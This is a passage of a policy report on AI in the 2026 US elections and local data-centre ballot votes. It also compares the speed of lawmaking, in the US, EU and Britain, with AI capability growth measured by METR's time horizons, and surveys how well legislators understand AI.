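The candidate's party predicts almost all of the results in these nine races, while the source of the AI money predicts very little. Republicans lost eight of the nine, whether AI groups had spent $81,000 or $4 million and regardless of which camp was helping. Public First's candidate in Alabama lost in a district that the state had redrawn to favour Republicans. The group succeeded in Colorado by opposing a Republican in a Democratic year.

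A sample of nine races, all chosen by super PACs, cannot rule out a smaller effect. Andrews's attacks on data centres may have gained a point or two of the vote, which would matter in a close race. A researcher could test this by comparing the swing in South Carolina with the swing in similar states where neither candidate talked about AI. Given the dispute over shark attacks, the researcher could also run the same comparison on pairs of states where AI was not an issue, to see how often it produces an "effect" there.

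By White's count, crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total mostly reflects crypto spending rather than AI spending.

### Direct votes on data centres

Local ballot measures put a single question to voters, so prices and party loyalty affect the result much less. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

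Many of the votes were decided by wide margins. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) names five Ohio communities where restrictions passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote. Earlier, in April, 66 per cent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved a measure that requires public consent for certain large tax-financing districts. Ballotpedia (2026) also found that the results of all four local measures decided by mid-August favoured tighter limits.

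These places are not representative of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where residents are already angry enough about a data centre to organise. The results do show that where opponents forced a vote, most voters agreed with them. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists voters' concerns as energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI development, which have little to do with what a frontier model can do.

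Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of about 20,000 people, went furthest. They recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned $1 billion data centre, which could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts of power, and changed the city's charter to prohibit data centres. Ali (2026), in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*, reports that both votes passed overwhelmingly. The votes were held in a separate special election in which people had to take an extra step to participate, according to Mobley (2026), in *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*. Turnout therefore probably favoured people with strong feelings about the project.

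The recall is still the clearest case in 2026 of voters punishing officials over AI infrastructure. Residents knew who the officials were and what they had done, and could remove them without also choosing a party to run the country. They acted before the data centre was operating, so voters can evidently respond to harm they only expect. Voters would find it much harder to punish officials over frontier models. A company can begin training one without any official's approval, in a place few people could name, and voters cannot recall a member of Congress.

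Data centres were only one part of the Texas governor's race. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, blamed Governor Greg Abbott for the speed of construction, promised a moratorium and defeated him. On September 21, six weeks before the election, Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. The timing fits the theory that politicians change course when they fear how voters will judge them, although it cannot establish his motive. If Abbott ordered the halt to stay in office, it failed, but it gave opponents of data centres part of what they wanted before anyone voted.

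Elections elsewhere changed who will decide about data centres. MultiState reports that Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium earlier in the year. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, wants a pause on construction, as does Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms. Georgia's voters also gave Democrats control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996. Ruddock traces the party's gains there to anger over electricity bills. A utility commission has a narrow job, so voters can punish its members over bills without giving up much on other issues.

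### What the votes bind

The local measures are legally binding, but they cover only land, permits and taxes. A city's charter is its basic law, so a council generally cannot lift a ban in the charter without going back to the voters. Edgewater, Florida, also wrote its ban into its charter. Other measures set zoning rules or overturned a decision to rezone a particular site. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operational conditions on large data-centre companies that seek tax breaks. A company willing to pay the full tax may be able to avoid those conditions.

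Each measure also applies only within the city. A company that cannot build in Piqua can look for a site in the next county, and one that already has its permits may claim a right to finish under the old rules. A state legislature can also often override a local ban. A statewide rule is harder to avoid. Campaigners in Ohio have proposed an initiative to ban any data centre that needs 25 megawatts or more, and Meta's project in Piqua could need about 1,400 megawatts.

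Governor-elect Hinojosa's promise of a moratorium is not binding. She can press for one once in office, but she wants it to last only until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027. Those laws would not cover AI models, so if they passed, construction could resume without any developer having to test a model or report what it could do.

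Voters can therefore control sites without controlling models. Suppose Meta gives up on Piqua and trains its next model in another state. The people of Piqua would have kept a very large building out of their city, but they could still lose work to the model or suffer a cyberattack carried out with it. Their vote would not affect how Meta tests the model or uses it internally, or when Meta releases it.

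Enough local bans on data centres could still limit AI itself, because frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) argues that the effects on AI capacity could be substantial. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If that happened, voters would have imposed a before-the-fact control on the industry without help from Congress.

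A halt to new data centre permits would be a blunt tool. The estimate covers planned capacity, so a halt would do little about models that companies are training in existing data centres. In Texas, developers are already building a 1,820-megawatt site called Stargate Frontier and a 6,400-megawatt site meant mostly for Anthropic, and a halt may not affect either. A shortage of computing power would also affect a hospital's scheduling tool as much as a dangerous model. Voters would slow the industry down, but developers would still decide what to build and what to cut. They might keep training their most capable models while raising prices for everyone else.

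### Claims of credit

Industry-backed groups and safety groups both had reasons to misdescribe the results. According to Hashim and colleagues, industry-backed groups argued before the vote that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for other people's wins. After the vote, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The press article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centres with contributing to Democratic victories.

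Hashim favours strong AI legislation and had reason to claim a mandate for it, but concluded that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Ruddock, who welcomes the backlash against data centres, warns that one issue rarely decides statewide and national campaigns. Their judgement fits the evidence better than either camp's.

Much of the AI groups' advertising was not about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. The Democratic arm of Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another ad promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Both ads appealed to voters' views of Donald Trump. In the Illinois primaries in March, material from AI and cryptocurrency groups mentioned those industries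 only occasionally (Fortune, 2026). The wins and losses of these groups' candidates therefore often did not reflect voters' views on AI.

Candidates' own ads were more pointed. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found paid messages about "tech accountability" from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns in 136 races for federal office or state governor. It found only two Democratic ads about big technology companies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and plainly wanted Democrats to win. Its count is still useful evidence that politicians expected the message to work, since campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, but it does not show that the message did work. The search terms it lists include "data center", "surveillance" and "kids online", but none refers to testing or licensing frontier models.

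One campaign tried to punish legislators for a vote on AI regulation. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) describes its $4 million of advertising against four House Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. In May 2025 all four had voted for a budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate later removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. This is retrospective voting of the kind Manin recommends, but it would be hard to learn much from the four results alone, because the incumbents had voted for an entire budget and were defending swing seats in a very bad year for their party. A fair test would compare them with other Republicans in similar districts who cast the same vote but did not face the ads.

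National swings between the parties do not affect primaries, which makes them useful for comparison. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PACs and still won his state Senate primary in June. Together with Lasher's victory in New York, this suggests that supporting AI regulation is at least safe in a primary in either party, though two races cannot show that it wins votes.

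Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, took the position most relevant to frontier AI. In October he called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He beat a Republican who had just over $1 million of support from a conservative AI group. So a candidate can propose a very strict before-the-fact control and still win a competitive state, at least in a strong year for the party. But El-Sayed also tied data centres to the cost of living, a leading concern for many voters, and nobody knows how many voters supported the ban or had even heard of it.

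### How politicians may read the result

The election can change AI policy even if AI changed few votes, because legislators act on what they believe about voters. White argues that cryptocurrency groups get much of their power in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the groups' losses have weakened that fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the AI industry's groups less as well, and thinks strong federal legislation in 2027 is much more likely.

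Leading the Future was in trouble before the vote. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, according to Hashim and Irwin. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the group still has just over $20 million, and one bad election may not deter its donors for long.

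Politicians who overestimate how much voters care about AI might regulate it more strictly than electoral pressure requires. They could also draw the narrower lesson that voters dislike data centres, and respond with rules on electricity bills and zoning. The 2026 results support the narrower lesson better, because the only votes that were clearly about AI were about where to build data centres.

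Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect voters in 2028 to judge whether politicians managed to do anything about AI. Democrats won with candidates who disagree about what to do, and any bill they pass before then needs President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Developers can keep training new models in the meantime.

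## Measurements of legislative speed against AI progress

The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 will sit until January 2029. How far AI will have advanced beyond what the law covers by then depends on how fast models improve and how long legislatures take to act.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book on the pacing problem, which is the law's lag behind technology. Marchant gives two causes. First, drafters write statutes around the products they know, as if technology would not change. Second, legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust, partly because agencies must go through more steps before issuing a rule.

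A faster legislature would still face the difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. In 2019 a government could have imposed almost any condition on the few laboratories training large language models, but nobody could have said which conditions would matter. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that Anthropic had gone public by November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Many investors would then lose money if a strict rule hurt the company.

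Retrospective voting works poorly on this account, because voters judge a technology by its results and so tend to do it late. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they can monitor closely and reverse easily. AI is easier to correct than a motorway network in one way, since developers keep replacing their models and a legislature can set conditions for the next one. But the companies' wealth and their customers' reliance on them are harder to undo.

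### Growth in capability over one term

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced with colleagues at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the hours a human expert would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Because the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the model's speed, a model with a five-hour horizon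 usually works several times faster than a person.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) recalculated it with more and longer tasks and found a steeper recent trend, with the horizon doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of about four months and reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November update.

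If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*D*) over a two-year term in the House of Representatives. The last column of the table shows the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, multiplied by that factor.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Where a horizon of 320 minutes ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | About 1.4 working weeks |
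| 131 days | 48-fold | About 6 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | About 8.5 working weeks |
| 89 days | About 300-fold | About 40 working weeks |

A bill that takes a year to pass and gives companies another year to prepare would therefore apply to models with a time horizon 11 to 300 times as long as when its sponsors introduced it, a range too wide to plan around. Estimates of past growth also vary. Opus 4.5 came out almost exactly two years, the length of a House term, after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Between the two models, the horizon grew 34-fold on METR's old set of tasks and 89-fold on its new set. The estimates differ because METR changed both the tasks and the system it used to run them.

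### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, but most work is messier. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covered tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

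Long tasks are the hardest to measure. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. In the January version, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the other 26. Errors in these times affect the length of the time horizon more than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

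However, equal multiples in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 was in the easier range, so the 89-fold figure overstates how much the models improved.

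The sharpest criticism comes from the writer Ramez Naam (2026), who compares projections from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The projected length for the best models in September is 26.7 hours, but the length based on the companies' data is about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The gaps are smaller, at 33-fold and 41-fold, when he uses projections for the companies' own models. One objection is that some of the work staff give to AI may be impossible, which would keep the measured lengths down however good the models became. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

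Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than projected. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continues, legislatures have more time than the table suggests.

How much a 64-fold rise in the time horizon dates a law depends on the law's provisions, and the effect is not proportional to the rise. A duty to report serious accidents suits a model with a horizon of five hours as well as one with a horizon of five weeks. A list of dangerous abilities to test for, or an exemption for models thought too weak to matter, goes out of date much sooner. The time horizon is therefore more useful for deciding how to write a law than for deciding whether to write one.

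### Faster progress at Anthropic

Every row of the table assumes a constant rate of growth, which METR's November report on Anthropic gives reason to doubt. Anthropic invited METR to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks from mid-August examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

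Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look bigger.

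METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Irwin and colleagues, the redacted material includes evidence that the acceleration might be continuous, which would mean the rate keeps rising.

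Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods for using it. If only the methods speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become about four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate is roughly ten times, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

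Her next claim, that this could compound extremely rapidly, is conditional. If better models make researchers faster still, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That assumes experiments don't become a bottleneck and that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to choosing what to research. METR's tests found models weak at making that choice, but METR also reported that Anthropic's progress had not hit an experiment bottleneck so far. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although employees saw signs that it soon might.

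If the rate of AI progress doubled, a two-year House term would see as much progress as four years did at the old pace. This doubling cannot simply be multiplied by the growth in the table, which uses a different measure and already includes some of the acceleration. Legislators would also learn of the change late. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration then under way, so anyone who relied on it would have planned for slower progress.

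### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive law on AI, so it is a good test of how long it takes to impose controls in advance.

| Date | Step | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for "foundation models" | 26 |
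| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on a text | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of those models | 63 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products apply | 87 |

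The original proposal for the EU AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants or controlling a lift. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. Member states had begun to discuss the gap before ChatGPT appeared, but the duties for developers of such models were worked out afterwards. This is an example of Marchant's first cause, because the drafters had written rules for the systems that existed in 2021.

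Thirty-two months passed between the release of ChatGPT and the first binding duties on general-purpose models. Over that period, the time horizon grows 24-fold if it doubles every seven months and 256-fold if it doubles every four. The duties were still relevant when they took effect because the Act defines these models by their generality. It also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models above that threshold must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can change the threshold without sending the whole Act back through the legislature.

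A more serious gap for frontier AI is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. If the most important developments happen inside the company, as METR's report suggests they might, the Act's main duties could begin only after those developments.

The later postponements have attracted more attention. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts, and negotiators reached a deal in May 2026. The official reason, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that the standards and support measures companies needed to apply the rules were not ready. The law firm Cooley dates the amending regulation's entry into force to 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties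 would have applied. Under the new dates set out by Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

The amendment took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the Act. It was a much simpler text, but its speed still shows that European institutions can work quickly when a deadline is close and the affected companies want the change. It also shows that a legislature can finish its work on a law that still depends on technical details others have yet to write.

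The delay is weaker evidence of failure to regulate frontier AI than the headlines implied, because the amendment did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role and added new prohibitions. As of December 2026, the Union has binding duties on developers of frontier models and the power to fine them, but most of the rules on risky uses will not apply for another year or more.

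The European Parliament that received the proposal for the AI Act took office in 2019 and adopted the final text in March 2024, three months before the next election. None of the Act's duties applied yet, so voters could judge it only by what it promised. At the election due in 2029, the last of the high-risk duties will have been in force for less than a year.

### Britain's missing bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won a majority of more than 170 seats in the House of Commons. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its programme, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list an AI bill. By the end of 2025 it had not published one.

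A British government with a large majority can pass almost any bill, and Parliament can act within days, so slow procedure cannot explain the delay to the AI bill. The Coronavirus Act of March 2020 became law six days after ministers introduced it, and in April 2025 Parliament passed a law in a single Saturday giving ministers control over a steelworks. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. Ministers also came to favour a broader bill that would cover copyright, which gave them more to settle first.

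In Britain, Labour made a specific promise on frontier AI, won the power to keep it, and put it off. This problem differs from the pacing problem and fits Manin's point that voters cannot make a winner keep a promise. Voters can punish Labour at the next general election, due by August 2029, but few are likely to choose a government on this issue. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 400-fold over a five-year Parliament.

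### Laws passed in days or weeks

The US Congress also moves quickly on occasion. Three emergency laws are the usual examples.

| Law | Time taken | Final votes |
|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001, on surveillance and terrorism | 45 days after the attacks of September 11, and 3 days after the final bill's introduction | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 2008, on rescuing banks | 13 days after the Treasury sent its first proposal | Senate 74–25, House 263–171 |
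| CARES Act, 2020, on relief during the pandemic | 8 days after its introduction in the Senate | Senate 96–0, House by voice vote |

Each of the three laws followed a visible emergency that affected nearly every legislator's constituents. Party leaders negotiated directly and mostly skipped the usual committee work. Much of the text already existed or was easy to write. The Justice Department had wanted some of the Patriot Act's powers for years, and the Treasury's first draft of the bank rescue was three pages long. These laws mainly gave money or powers to existing agencies. A licensing system for AI developers would need new expertise and possibly a new agency, so much of the work would come after the law passed.

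The bank rescue is the most instructive of the three because it nearly failed. The House rejected it on September 29, 2008, by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell sharply that afternoon, and four days later the House passed a revised version with 58 more votes in favour. The fall gave members immediate evidence, five weeks before an election, of the harm inaction might do. AI has no comparable signal, because a worrying test result inside a company moves no public index, and news of rapid progress may well push share prices up.

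The same cases show some of the drawbacks of legislating quickly. Few members of Congress had time to study the Patriot Act, and Congress spent years arguing about powers it had granted in weeks. An AI law written in the week after an accident would probably address that accident and could miss quite different dangers.

Some people who expect recursive self-improvement soon have concluded that legislation cannot arrive in time. The journalist Kelsey Piper disagrees. Hashim and colleagues quote her argument that if legislation and treaties were too slow, the only option would be to persuade companies to slow down voluntarily, which she calls "a terrible plan". Shakeel Hashim makes a similar case. He grants that the prospects for a federal law within months look grim, but points out that Congress can move fast when it wants to and that a growing number of members want to ban recursive self-improvement.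 He thinks the states offer the best chance of quick action, and notes that California is considering powers to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns.

The argument is sound but limited. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist and one of the more worried experts, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third. Even on that estimate, a law passed in 2027 would have a two-thirds chance of coming before superintelligence. Giving up on legislation makes sense only if its chance of success is negligible whether or not superintelligence arrives within a year, and the emergency laws show that the chance is not negligible.

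Congress passed its emergency laws in 2001 after the September 11 attacks, in 2008 after banks had failed, and in 2020 after the virus had begun to kill Americans and close businesses. These laws do not show that Congress will act on a forecast. The forecaster Nate Silver predicts, with medium confidence, that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would shift opinion very rapidly. If so, Congress could pass a law within weeks of a serious but limited accident, but it would have no time to pass one if a catastrophe came first.

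### Legal devices for speed

Legislators can partly make up for slow lawmaking by deciding in advance how a law will change. The simplest way is a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it. Congress attached one to 16 provisions of the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree. The sunset clauses forced debates but did not reliably remove outdated rules.

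In AI law, it matters a great deal which provisions expire. If a testing requirement lapses after three years, developers who dislike it only have to prevent a renewal vote, which is much easier than winning one. If an exemption lapses, developers who want to keep it have to argue for renewal. Legislators who worry about the pacing problem should therefore put expiry dates on exemptions, liability shields and federal rules that override state laws, and be more careful about putting them on protections.

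Triggers, which impose stricter duties once a developer meets a condition set by the legislature, are better suited to a technology that may change between sessions because they don't require another vote. The AI Act's computing threshold works this way. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it misses models that become more capable through better methods, and Cotra thinks AI is now speeding up the development of those methods. A threshold based on ability would catch such models, but METR's difficulty with tasks above 16 hours shows that testers can run out of suitable tests just as a trigger begins to matter.

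It can also be hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy includes one for dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which the company defines roughly as twice the earlier rate. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read the same policy alongside METR's report and concluded that the company had probably already crossed it. A disagreement over a few months is minor for a voluntary policy, but if a law halted training at that point, those months would be worth billions of dollars. A legal trigger therefore needs an independent body with access to internal data to decide when the condition is met. It also needs a default for when nobody can measure the ability well, and the safer default is to apply the stricter duties.

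Broadly worded duties stay applicable for longer than detailed ones. A law could require developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, and leave regulators and courts to work out what that means for each generation of models. Broad wording proved useful in the bank rescue. Congress authorised the Treasury to buy "troubled assets" but defined them so widely that, eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks instead. Under a narrower law, the Treasury would have had to go back to Congress in the middle of the crisis.

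Broad laws give developers less certainty and officials more power. They also shift the delay from passing the law to working out its details. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the duties were broad and companies were waiting for standards to explain them. Pepper Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that companies would strongly influence those details.

Fast-track procedure guarantees a vote by a fixed date and limits debate and amendments. In its strongest version, a decision takes effect unless the legislature stops it. Congress had prevented nearly all major closures of military bases for a decade before a 1990 law let an independent commission draw up a list of bases to close. If the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days. Congress never did, and the closures went ahead. An AI law could similarly let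 an agency's emergency order to pause a training run take effect unless the legislature rejected it by a deadline.

Under such a procedure, Congress could overturn an order only by passing a resolution that the president may veto, so a president who favoured the order could keep it in place against the wishes of a majority. Voters would also find it harder to hold anyone responsible, because a member of Congress could complain about the agency's order without having voted for it. Requiring Congress to vote on every order within, say, 60 days would solve much of this second problem. The order could still stop the training run at once, and each member would have a recorded vote to defend at the next election.

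## Studies of what legislators know about AI and about their voters

A fast procedure helps legislators only if they know what to decide. They may not understand how AI models work, may be unable to see what companies do with them, and may misjudge what their constituents want. These problems need different remedies. Legislators with expert staff to explain the models would still need other ways to learn about accidents that companies have kept quiet and how voters feel about a testing law.

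### What officials understand

Much of the best evidence on American officials is a few years old and comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials for researchers, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 504 in spring 2023.

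Over both waves, 54 per cent of officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and about 30 per cent did. Many were unsure about AI's larger consequences. For example, 26 per cent answered "I don't know" when asked how it would affect international conflicts. Officials' opinions still changed a great deal in a year.

| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
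| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Officials evidently want rules even before they feel informed. The greater risk is that they support rules that fail to address the problem. In the same surveys, 72 per cent favoured regulation to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but a law with that wording might not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

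Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what the government should do. That looks like the familiar dispute over the role of government, which better briefings on the technical facts are unlikely to settle.

Officials were also poor at foreseeing their role in AI policy. In the two surveys, 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. By November 2026, dozens of towns had voted on data centres. Some of these officials may not have counted a zoning dispute as a decision about AI, but local governments came to deal with AI through such disputes.

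The surveys measured how informed officials felt, which may differ from what they knew. An official may feel well informed after reading one confidently written article. A few factual questions, such as whether developers use models internally before releasing them, would measure officials' knowledge better.

Recent surveys of state legislators are smaller. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March poll answered by 40 of the Ohio General Assembly's 132 members. Most used AI in their legislative work, but the poll still found confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so. Drafting a speech with a chatbot teaches a legislator very little about how a company tests an unreleased model. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with case studies from Idaho, Colorado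 and Illinois to learn whether AI policy is losing its early bipartisan character. The country has about 7,400 state legislators, so a sample of this size can reveal broad differences between the parties but not much about any one state.

Members of Congress seldom answer surveys, and critics tend to judge their knowledge by embarrassing moments at hearings. In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users did not pay, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran advertisements. Legislators often ask questions whose answers they know in order to get a statement on the record, so the exchange is weak evidence that Congress does not understand technology, though people still cite it as proof.

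Several states have set up groups to study AI. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) compares their membership and powers. One proposal in Alaska was for a task force of seven legislators. Such a group could give a legislature a few members who know the subject well, but what they learn would depend on which witnesses they heard, and AI companies can readily supply witnesses.

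### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to employ its own experts to reduce this dependence. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office operated from 1974 until 1995. The office had about 200 staff at its largest and published roughly 750 reports in total. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose its studies. For each study, the staff consulted a panel of outside experts, companies and affected groups, then set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each. They didn't recommend an option, so that members of either party could use the report.

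In 1983 the office reviewed research on lie detectors and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from doing so. In 1988 the office studied President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles and found a significant chance that its software would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. Nobody could test the software in a real nuclear attack. Legislators face a similar difficulty when they have to decide about an AI system whose worst failures nobody can safely reproduce.

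Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and they ended the office's funding the next year. Some of them considered the office biased towards Democrats. Critics also complained that its studies took too long, often 18 months or more. Such delays would be a bigger problem for AI, because models can improve a great deal in that time. An office for AI would need to publish short, frequent updates alongside its long studies.

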